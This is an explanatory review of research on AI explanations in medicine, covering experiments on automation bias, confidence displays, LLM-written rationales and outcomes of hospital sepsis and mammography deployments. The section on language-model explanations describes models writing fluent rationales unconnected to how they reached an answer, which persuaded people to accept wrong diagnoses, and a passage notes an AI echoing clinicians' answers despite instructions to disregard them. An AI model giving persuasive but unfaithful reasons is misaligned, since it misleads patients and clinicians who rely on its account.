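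If researchers count only full agreement, a doctor who takes half the advice looks the same as one who ignores it. This may be partly why explanations seemed to change opinions but not decisions. A doctor who takes only part of the advice may also give a patient a combination of treatments that neither the AI nor the doctor would have chosen alone.

Explanations seemed to make clinicians think harder in at least some cases. They rated cases as more difficult when they saw the alternative treatments than when they had no AI. One clinician was surprised that the chart highlighted a blood test of kidney function instead of the pressure in a central vein, and tried to guess where the recommendation came from. The study can't show whether the extra effort was worthwhile, or whether the clinicians who ignored the AI were better calibrated than those who relied on it, because there was no agreed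 right answer for any of the four patients.

### Making people decide first

If clinicians don't engage with explanations, one remedy is to make them think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely weigh each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is, which an explanation can improve just by being there.

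They tested three ways of interrupting this habit on 199 non-clinicians recruited online. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. Some saw the advice and explanation straight away. The others either decided first and could change their answer after seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button to see it.

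On meals where the AI was wrong, people working without it identified the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the explained advice immediately and 27% for those in the three slower designs. The slower designs therefore prevented a bit less than half of this loss in accuracy. Over all the meals, accuracy was about the same with the slower designs (33%) as with immediate advice (35%), and roughly double the 17% without AI.

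Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but no more likely to follow its correct ones. The slower designs helped most among participants who enjoy mental effort, but people found them more complex, and a busy nurse might click through the extra step.

Recent tests with doctors are less encouraging. Jackson and colleagues found only one eligible study of whether clinicians do better seeing the AI's recommendation before or after making their own assessment, and in that study they did better seeing it before. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), the AI became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Half of the 48 doctors saw its advice first, and half made their own assessment first. The doctors' trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03, with no significant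 difference between the groups. Only six doctors reported the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system.

Making an assessment first didn't keep the doctors confident in their own judgment either. Their confidence before they saw the advice fell over the four blocks, although their accuracy without it did not fall.

A clinician who decides first can also affect the AI's answer. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial, clinicians used an AI tool for either a first or a second opinion. In the 58 cases the researchers checked, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output in 48% of second-opinion cases, against 3% of first-opinion cases. Nearly all the clinicians in both groups said seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence. But if a clinician has already given the AI a list of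 diagnoses and it returns the same list, the agreement is weak evidence that the list is right. Developers could avoid this by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the clinician's.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence score gives clinicians a reason to trust some predictions more than others. Chapagai and colleagues found that a model's confidence predicted its errors on chest X-rays much better than its heat maps did. However, the score has to be calibrated. If a model is right about only 70% of the cases it marks as 90% certain, a clinician who believes the score will trust those predictions too much.

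Clinicians also have to use the AI's certainty score. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, the explained version showed clinicians how certain the AI was, but their average trust was almost the same for high-certainty diagnoses (6.95) and low-certainty ones (6.96). Buçinca and colleagues tested a version that showed people when the AI was unsure, and it did no better than explanations alone.

Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested uncertainty displays with clinicians. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance dropped when that certainty was high, possibly because doctors stopped checking. In the other, explanations helped experts with low-certainty advice but did not help non-experts. This is a problem for the safety case, since less experienced clinicians presumably need the most help with doubtful advice.

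Psychologists at a Danish online clinic were more enthusiastic about the model they tried for *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025). It predicts which of four treatments suits a patient and draws its uncertainty as a shape, which is wide and flat when uncertainty is high. In interviews, the psychologists said this display fitted their own sense that such decisions are ambiguous, but they would trust the model only for low-risk uses, such as screening patients before an interview. This caution sounds well placed, but the patient records were synthetic and the researchers didn't measure whether the psychologists rejected wrong predictions.

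### Training and feedback

Clinicians often ask to understand AI better. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a survey of acute care staff, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. Training that explains how AI works might therefore raise trust without making clinicians better at spotting errors.

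The evidence on training is thin and mixed. Among the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, one found that educational sessions didn't change clinicians' trust, and another found that telling them how well the AI performed increased it. Of two studies on whether knowing more about AI improved decisions, one found no effect and the other found that it made them worse. Strong and colleagues report that targeted training was associated with better diagnosis and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. The findings may differ because general knowledge of AI is less useful than practice with one tool and its typical mistakes, but neither review tests this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that language models may help doctors more when the doctors also receive AI training.

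Researchers have barely tried the most obvious remedy, telling clinicians how often they were right to follow or reject the AI. None of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one followed how their use of the AI changed over time. Doctors seem unlikely to work this out without feedback, since few noticed the AI's decline in the 2026 experiment. The Danish psychologists asked for continuing evaluation data for much the same reason.

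A hospital could send its nurses a monthly count of how many sepsis alerts were correct, and how many of the alerts they dismissed turned out to be real. These counts would help nurses decide how much to trust the alerts overall, but not which individual alerts to doubt.

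## Are explanations written by language models safer or riskier?

A language model's written reasons help people without medical training more than older kinds of explanation do when the AI is right, and harm them more when it is wrong. The evidence for doctors is mixed, and the effect depends partly on how the model presents its reasons.

Software calculates a heat map or a SHAP chart from the model that made the prediction, whereas a language model simply writes its rationale, which may have nothing to do with how it produced the answer. Khanna and colleagues argued that it can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. It can also write a careful page of reasons in seconds at almost no cost, so that page is much weaker evidence of thought than the same page from a colleague.

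Written explanations have one advantage over heat maps because they make claims a reader can check. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, describe a doctor who noticed that the AI had wrongly said a patient had a fever. The patient felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The doctor objected and the model corrected itself. Whether written explanations make patients safer depends on how often readers catch and challenge such errors.

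### Lay people and photographs of moles

The clearest comparison of written reasons with older explanations comes from dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. In the first, 623 members of the public learned the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as an uneven border, and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person was randomly assigned to one of four displays: the AI's answer and confidence alone, or these with a heat map, similar images, or reasons written by GPT-4V. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. GPT-4V wrote reasons for another model's answer, so the experiment tests how people respond to a plausible argument that can't describe how the answer was produced.

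People were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how much each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays fall in the same order in every column, so those that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. We'd expect this if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often. The differences in overall accuracy between the displays weren't statistically significant. The extra loss from written reasons when the AI was wrong was only just significant, at 4.8 points in the study's statistical model (confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

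Most of the overall gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Since half the photographs showed harmless moles and the total gain was 6.1 points, accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. Reassuring people about harmless moles saves some needless appointments, but it does little to catch cancer.

People also struggled to tell good reasons from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated every explanation's quality. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people given written reasons gained 11.7 points more than those shown heat maps and 9.2 more than those shown similar images. When the AI was wrong, written reasons weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

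GPT-4V rarely described a sign that wasn't in the photograph. More often it applied a textbook criterion to a feature that was faint or only partly present. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. A dermatologist knows that many harmless moles are lopsided, but someone who had learned the warning signs ten minutes earlier would see the asymmetry and believe they had checked the diagnosis.

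The problem extends beyond skin conditions. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes an MIT Media Lab experiment in which people compared answers to medical questions from doctors and an AI without knowing which was which. They found the AI's answers more thorough and easier to understand, and they preferred them even when the AI was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, points out that when a wrong AI answer has persuaded a patient, the doctor has to both make the diagnosis and talk the patient out of the wrong one.

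### When written reasons are worth having

These figures show how accurate an AI has to be before written reasons help the average lay person. Compared with the bare answer, the reasons add 13.4 − 8.6 = 4.8 points when the AI is right and cost 21.1 − 14.6 = 6.5 points when it is wrong. If the AI is right a fraction p of the time, the reasons raise team accuracy when

4.8p > 6.5(1 − p), which means p > 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%

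With the AI right 10 times in 12, the calculation predicts an advantage of 2.9 points, which matches the measured difference (7.7 − 4.8 = 2.9). For Khanna and colleagues' medical students, who lost less when the AI was wrong, the same calculation gives a break-even of 44%.

The 58% break-even is rough. If the gain is right but the true extra loss is at the top of its confidence interval, the break-even rises to 66%. The calculation also assumes that people respond to the AI the same way however often it fails, but someone who noticed it failing four times in ten would probably stop believing it.

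An AI that is right 83% of the time is well above this threshold, but the average counts every mistake as equally bad. At that accuracy, adding written reasons corrects about 40 decisions in every 1,000 and makes about 11 others wrong. The reasons therefore do more harm than good if each new mistake is, on average, more than about 3.7 times as harmful as each one they prevent. That could easily happen with moles, because false reassurance about a melanoma can be fatal, while a needless appointment takes up an afternoon.

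If the AI were more accurate, its reasons would help more on average, adding 4.2 points to a reader's accuracy at 95% instead of 2.9. But each remaining error would still be more dangerous with reasons than without them, because a persuasive argument for a wrong answer lowers a reader's accuracy by 21 points instead of 15.

Accuracy also varies within a single product. A tool that is right 85% of the time overall might be right less than half the time on a rare disease, or when it raises an alarm. Most of COMPOSER's alarms, for example, were false in testing. The 58% figure comes from lay people, so it doesn't apply directly to nurses. Still, attaching fluent explanations to alarms that are mostly false looks like a bad idea unless the reader can check the explanations.

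### Primary care doctors

In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, which used a harder task, 153 primary care doctors looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. They had help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, the doctors' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and using it raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

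In this experiment, doctors gained the most, 25.8 points, when they saw only the answer, and the least, 17.7 points, when they also saw written reasons. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the work, that clinicians performed best with no explanation. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations held doctors back.

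The doctors' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that medical knowledge protected them from wrong advice. But a group that is right 11.5% of the time has very little accuracy to lose. A doctor who would have diagnosed a case of Lyme disease as eczema, but instead copied the AI's wrong suggestion of ringworm, has followed bad advice without lowering the accuracy score.

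Xu and colleagues also count a person as deferential if they answered wrongly on every photograph the AI got wrong. This second measure has the same weakness. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all two or three of those photographs about three times in four, and so be counted as deferential just for not knowing the answers. The measure is much more informative for lay people judging moles, who were right about 70% of the time unaided, because the equivalent figure for them is roughly 9%.

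The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students and found more deferential people among them than among the doctors. They argue from this that expertise, not task difficulty, explains the difference between doctors and the public. This is decent evidence, but students who know less dermatology would be classed as deferential more often even if they never followed the AI.

I would put more weight on the calibration result if the groups were larger.

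Among the roughly 40 doctors who saw written reasons, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 among doctors without AI. The difference was statistically significant and held even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened the correlation in those cases. This could matter in a clinic because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order a biopsy or refer the patient. In the Columbia DBMI article, Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence.

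### Reasoning steps or a list of possibilities

Radiologists had far more accuracy to lose in the experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The researchers recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, which made 2,020 assessments in all. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief case for each, or a chain of thought, meaning step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. (Developers of the most capable models also read these chains to monitor what a model is doing.)

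| Format | AI's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong (last column), only the step-by-step format was significantly better than no AI. It also did better than the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors.

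The table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses just as often as those who saw the short answer. When the AI's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation was wrong, they followed it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the explanation was also right (90.8%). Radiologists checking the steps closely would probably have followed the diagnosis less often when the explanation was wrong.

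Part of the gain came from the AI itself. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when asked to reason step by step, 15 when asked for a short answer, and 13 when asked for a list, counting only the first item. A regression that controlled for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the step-by-step format. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the patients GPT-4 diagnosed correctly in all three formats or incorrectly in all three. Radiologists' accuracy was then 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second check excludes the patients for whom AI support mattered most. Still, step-by-step prompting may mainly help the model, and radiologists may benefit more from better advice than from better explanations.

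The result for the list is surprising, because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses and a list seems to encourage that. Under FDA's 2022 guidance, software even had to offer more than one option to avoid regulation as a medical device. But a list may mislead doctors when it leaves out the right diagnosis, as it did for a 59-year-old woman who had been blind in one eye for years and had a mass in that eye and tumours in her liver. The right answer was a melanoma of the eye, which the step-by-step version named. The list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by four other diagnoses, none of them melanoma, so a radiologist who picked carefully from the five would still have been wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite older psychological research suggesting that the more options people see, the more complete the set seems.

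The 80% figure is somewhat uncertain because the AI's first suggestion was wrong for only seven patients with the list, and for four or five with the other formats. One or two believable mistakes could shift these rates a lot. The AI also made different mistakes in different formats, so the list may have had more believable ones.

### Changing the format or changing the AI

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 general practitioners in China to diagnose 40 patients each using a prototype medical chatbot. They separately varied the chatbot's reliability and the format of its explanations, which was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The chatbot made more mistakes in half of the blocks of cases than in the others.

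Format had no significant effect on accuracy, which ranged from 95.5% to 97.3% across the four formats. But doctors rated their trust in the AI at 4.17 on a five-point scale when it used highlighted text and 3.02 when it used a table, although the underlying information was the same. They took about 106 seconds per case with flowcharts and 88 to 93 seconds with the other formats.

The doctors' accuracy fell from 97.5% with the more reliable AI to 95.5% with the less reliable one. Their trust also fell, from 4.66 to 2.72, so they noticed that the AI had got worse. They spent 14 seconds longer on each case with the less reliable AI, perhaps because they were checking it.

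The experiment's task was too easy to reveal much about catching errors. Doctors had up to 90 seconds with the patient's notes before they saw the AI's advice, and then chose from three diagnoses. The two-point difference in accuracy was about nine decisions out of 880. The experiment also had no group without an explanation. The result is still useful to anyone buying such a tool, because changing only the layout shifted the doctors' trust by more than a point but barely changed their accuracy.

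### Planted errors and trained doctors

Training doctors to be sceptical of language models is an obvious safeguard. Qazi and colleagues studied doctors with such training in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

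Doctors offered unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half the recommendations in the second group contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large, or close to 30 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so some in the second group never saw the errors.

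The trial shows that bad AI advice can still mislead doctors after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The comparison group had good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from the errors with the loss of useful help. A group working without AI might have scored in between. Every wrong diagnosis came with supporting text, so the trial can't separate the harm done by the model's arguments from the harm done by its answers.

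### Who should go first?

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Half the participants in their experiments did this. The other half saw the AI's advice with the photograph, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Showing the advice at the start raised the share of deferential people by about 8 percentage points among the public and by 19 percentage points among doctors who read written reasons.

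Both figures are uncertain. The increase among the public wasn't significant once the researchers allowed for other differences between the groups. The 153 doctors were spread over eight combinations of display and order, about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. By the second round, final accuracy was about the same in either order, for doctors and for the public.

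Everett and colleagues found a small advantage in the other direction. Their 70 clinicians diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case, listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised both. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion, and 85% when it gave the first opinion. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

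The two sets of results are compatible if the order mainly affects how much people defer. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI scored 87% alone, well above the unaided clinicians, so deferring to it would usually help. Deferring would do more harm with a weaker AI, or one that fails on particular kinds of patient. Even in this study, among clinicians who wrote their own answers first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's view, though they rose in 52.

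Letting the clinician go first also makes the AI's opinion less independent, both in its diagnoses and in its suggested next steps, such as which test to order. The AI's next steps included all of the clinician's in 52% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 24% when the AI went first. The clinician's answers sometimes influenced the AI even though it had been instructed to disregard them.

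## What happened to patients when hospitals deployed explained and unexplained AI?

Patients did better after several hospitals began using AI, but none of the deployments below shows that explanations caused the improvement. A hospital that switches on a sepsis alert usually also trains its staff, decides who will respond and starts watching sepsis care more closely. Researchers then compare its patients with patients treated without any of these changes, so they can't separate any effect of the explanations from the effects of everything else. In some studies, they can't isolate even the combined effect of the changes.

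### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which is fairly readable, but Epic shared the details only with its customers. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) says users could hover to see which parameters the model took into account, which gave them a basic explanation.

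In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a validation of the model using records of 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised alerts in 18% of stays. About 840 of the roughly 6,900 stays with an alert involved sepsis, or about one in eight. The validation compared scores with diagnoses after the fact, so it doesn't show how many patients came to harm. Doctors presumably recognised many of the missed cases themselves.

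The model also seems to have learned partly from what doctors were already doing. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 article, reports that the model's success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. One of the model's inputs was antibiotics. Patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, but an alert based on the prescription doesn't help the doctor who ordered it.

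A faithful list of inputs could have revealed this to anyone who considered why it included "antibiotics". In practice, the deciding evidence came from comparing scores with diagnoses. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, which makes it much harder to follow than the first version. Each hospital can tune it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients.

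| | Version 1 (logistic regression) | Version 2 (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The opaque version did better at every site. Epic also fixed problems with the first version's data and added the local tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability. But a hospital that insisted on the more readable version would have had about twice as many false alarms for the same number of cases caught. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

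Measured accuracy also depends on the hospital and the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan reports that Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model's second version at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. At one possible threshold, it caught 82% of cases, but clinicians would have had to assess about nine patients for each case found.

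None of these validations measured whether the alerts improved patient outcomes. They do show what a hospital can learn from a silent trial before any patient's care depends on the model.

### TREWS and the problem of prompt responders

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. Its page listed the model's input measurements and their values, and starred the most important ones. The clinician then had to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) explains that the developers ranked each input by how much the predicted risk changed when they replaced the patient's value with the population average, which is a simple form of feature attribution.

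The main study of TREWS, published in 2022, covered five hospitals. It compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours to those whose alert nobody evaluated in that time. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower in the first group.

Everyone in this comparison had TREWS, including the starred list, so the result can't show the effect of the explanations. It may not show the effect of the alerts either, because of confounding. Clinicians on an overwhelmed ward might respond late to alerts and also give worse care in general, which would link late responses to worse outcomes even if the delays did no harm.

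In an invented example, the alert has no effect. Of 1,000 sepsis patients on quiet shifts, 8% die, and of 1,000 on busy shifts, 14% die. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of alerts on quiet shifts and 40% on busy ones.

| | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 64 deaths in 800 | 56 deaths in 400 | 120 deaths in 1,200 (10%) |
| Not confirmed promptly | 16 deaths in 200 | 84 deaths in 600 | 100 deaths in 800 (12.5%) |

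Mortality could be 20% lower after a prompt confirmation even if confirming alerts saved nobody, because differences between patients can produce such a gap. Textbook sepsis is easy to confirm quickly, while a patient with a confusing set of illnesses takes longer to diagnose and may be more likely to die anyway. The TREWS study adjusted for as many of these differences as possible, so confounding probably doesn't explain the whole 18.7% difference, but the study describes the result as an association.

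Clinicians at the five hospitals evaluated 89% of TREWS's 31,591 alerts. Henry and colleagues say that users of most systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, unless the hospital has dedicated staff. To find out why clinicians responded to TREWS, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed thresholds. They didn't think that understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decisions, and few had time to explore the features it had marked as important.

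The clinicians said they trusted TREWS because they had watched it work, colleagues recommended it, and they could read about how the developers had tested it. One wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study were similar to their own. These are self-reports, and all the interviewees had used the system for at least six months, so they were unlikely to include anyone who had given up on it because it was opaque.

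After feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it sent an alert, and this may have mattered more than the stars. The warning came less early, but a doctor who got an alert could go to the bedside and find something wrong. Clinicians could therefore check the recommendation without checking the model's reasoning, much as radiologists can check a marked spot on a scan.

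### COMPOSER, before and after

The San Diego study of COMPOSER compared all septic patients before and after the introduction of alerts with lists of reasons, so its result does not depend on a comparison with a group that responded late. Boussina and colleagues estimate that the alerts cut septic patients' deaths in hospital by 1.9 percentage points, or 17%, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 3.5 points. That would be about 22 lives saved in five months.

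The raw drop in deaths was smaller. In the 705 days before the alerts, 10.3% of septic patients died in hospital, compared with 9.5% in the 145 days afterwards. By a rough calculation, chance alone could move this 0.8-point difference by about 1.9 points either way. The larger estimate comes from comparing the 9.5% with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted would have died without the alerts, based on earlier trends, the season, the number of patients and how ill they were.

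Some adjustment makes sense because the alerts began in December and septic patients tend to do worse in winter. But 1.1 of the 1.9 points come from a rise in deaths that was predicted, not observed, so the benefit was smaller if the prediction was too high.

The definition of sepsis might also have affected the result. The hospitals counted patients as septic only if they had organ dysfunction and clinicians had taken blood cultures and given antibiotics for several days. If the alerts led doctors to test and treat milder cases, the count would include more patients who were likely to survive, and the death rate would fall even if the alerts prevented no deaths. The hospitals did count more septic patients after the alerts began, about 7.9 a day compared with 7.2 before. But winter infections could equally explain the increase, and the patients' recorded severity of illness didn't change.

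The alerts may have helped by prompting nurses to notify doctors, but much of the difference in treatment times probably reflects differences between the patients or shifts, as in the TREWS example. When a nurse answered that they would notify a doctor, the patient got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than when a nurse closed the alert without answering. But patients also got antibiotics about 19 hours sooner when the nurse said that treatment was already under way, and about 13 hours sooner when the nurse said there was no suspected infection, though this last difference just missed significance. A nurse who suspects no infection is unlikely to be speeding up antibiotics.

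The reasons could still have contributed, for instance by giving nurses something specific to tell the doctor. But the two emergency departments had the same model and display, and mortality fell significantly only in the one at a "safety net" hospital, which serves many poorer patients. That hospital may have had more room to improve, or the other may have had too few patients to show a change.

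The San Diego team also did a lot that had nothing to do with explanations. Doctors reviewed the model's output in real time before any nurse saw it, and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. The team also surveyed and trained the nurses, and checked the model's performance every two weeks after launch. The average nurse got fewer than two alerts a month, which must have made each one easier to take seriously.

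### Hospitals that put a person in between

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch is a deep-learning model whose reasoning nobody can interpret. *The Human Body Is a Black Box*, a 2020 conference paper by its designers, argues for building relationships with the staff and respecting their professional discretion. Nurses on a rapid response team watched the scores and phoned the emergency doctors about patients who concerned them, so a doctor could ask the nurse, who had looked at the record, for the reason.

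During its six-month pilot at Duke, Sepsis Watch identified about 14 patients a day who met the criteria for sepsis and seven more at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review. But Boussina and colleagues noted in January 2024 that nobody had yet reported outcomes for its patients. The pilot is therefore good evidence that a hospital can run an opaque model in routine care, but it doesn't show whether the lack of explanations helped or harmed patients.

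Other hospitals that relied on intermediaries did measure outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI that gave advice to clinicians. In one, at 19 US hospitals, nurses working remotely reviewed hourly risk scores for patients on ordinary wards. Among patients who triggered an alert, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower than among similar patients at hospitals that hadn't yet introduced the system (confidence interval 10% to 22%). This design is better than a before-and-after comparison because a change affecting all the hospitals, such as a bad flu season, can't produce the difference by itself. However, the hospitals that adopted the system first could still have differed from the others in other ways.

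The review also included a randomised trial of Epic's sepsis model, which performed badly in Michigan. A single hospital randomly assigned 598 emergency patients with sepsis to standard care or to care in which the model's warning appeared in their record and a pharmacist was automatically notified. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5.

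In this trial, a mediocre model improved care, probably because its warning reached a pharmacist whose job was to get antibiotics to patients. The trial was small and took place at one hospital, but random assignment removes most of the confounding that affects the TREWS and COMPOSER studies. The trial can't separate the pharmacist's effect from the warning's.

Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit of such tools seems to depend as much on how hospitals route and act on alerts as on the models' accuracy. Of the nine studies, the TREWS study compared prompt responses with late ones, and the others compared care with and without AI. The conclusion therefore rests on comparing different hospitals and tools, and should be treated with the same caution as any claim about explanations.

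### What Swedish radiologists saw

The best evidence on medical images comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. The AI, Transpara, scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. According to its maker, ScreenPoint Medical (2024), one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw all the scores, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on some examinations.

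According to FDA's summary of a slightly later version, reproduced by Innolitics (2022), each marked area also has its own score from 0 to 100. The marks and scores show a radiologist where to look and how worried to be, but not why a shadow looks malignant. They are closer to the boxes on chest X-rays in earlier experiments than to a written explanation.

MASAI's researchers wanted the display to sway radiologists, aiming "to introduce a beneficial bias" (Imaging Technology News, 2025). Radiologists might recall fewer healthy women if they knew that an examination was low-risk, and look harder if they knew that it was high-risk. Most work on explanations treats the AI's influence as a danger to be managed, but in MASAI it was part of the design, which is reasonable if the scores are accurate.

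*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which women or their doctors found between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

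With about 53,000 women in each group, there were roughly 82 interval cancers with AI-supported screening and 93 with double reading. Chance could easily produce this 12% reduction. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported screening did not increase interval cancers by more than a set margin compared with double reading.

The increase in the share of cancers detected is more certain, but it needs careful reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The share detected is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

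with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%, close to the published figure

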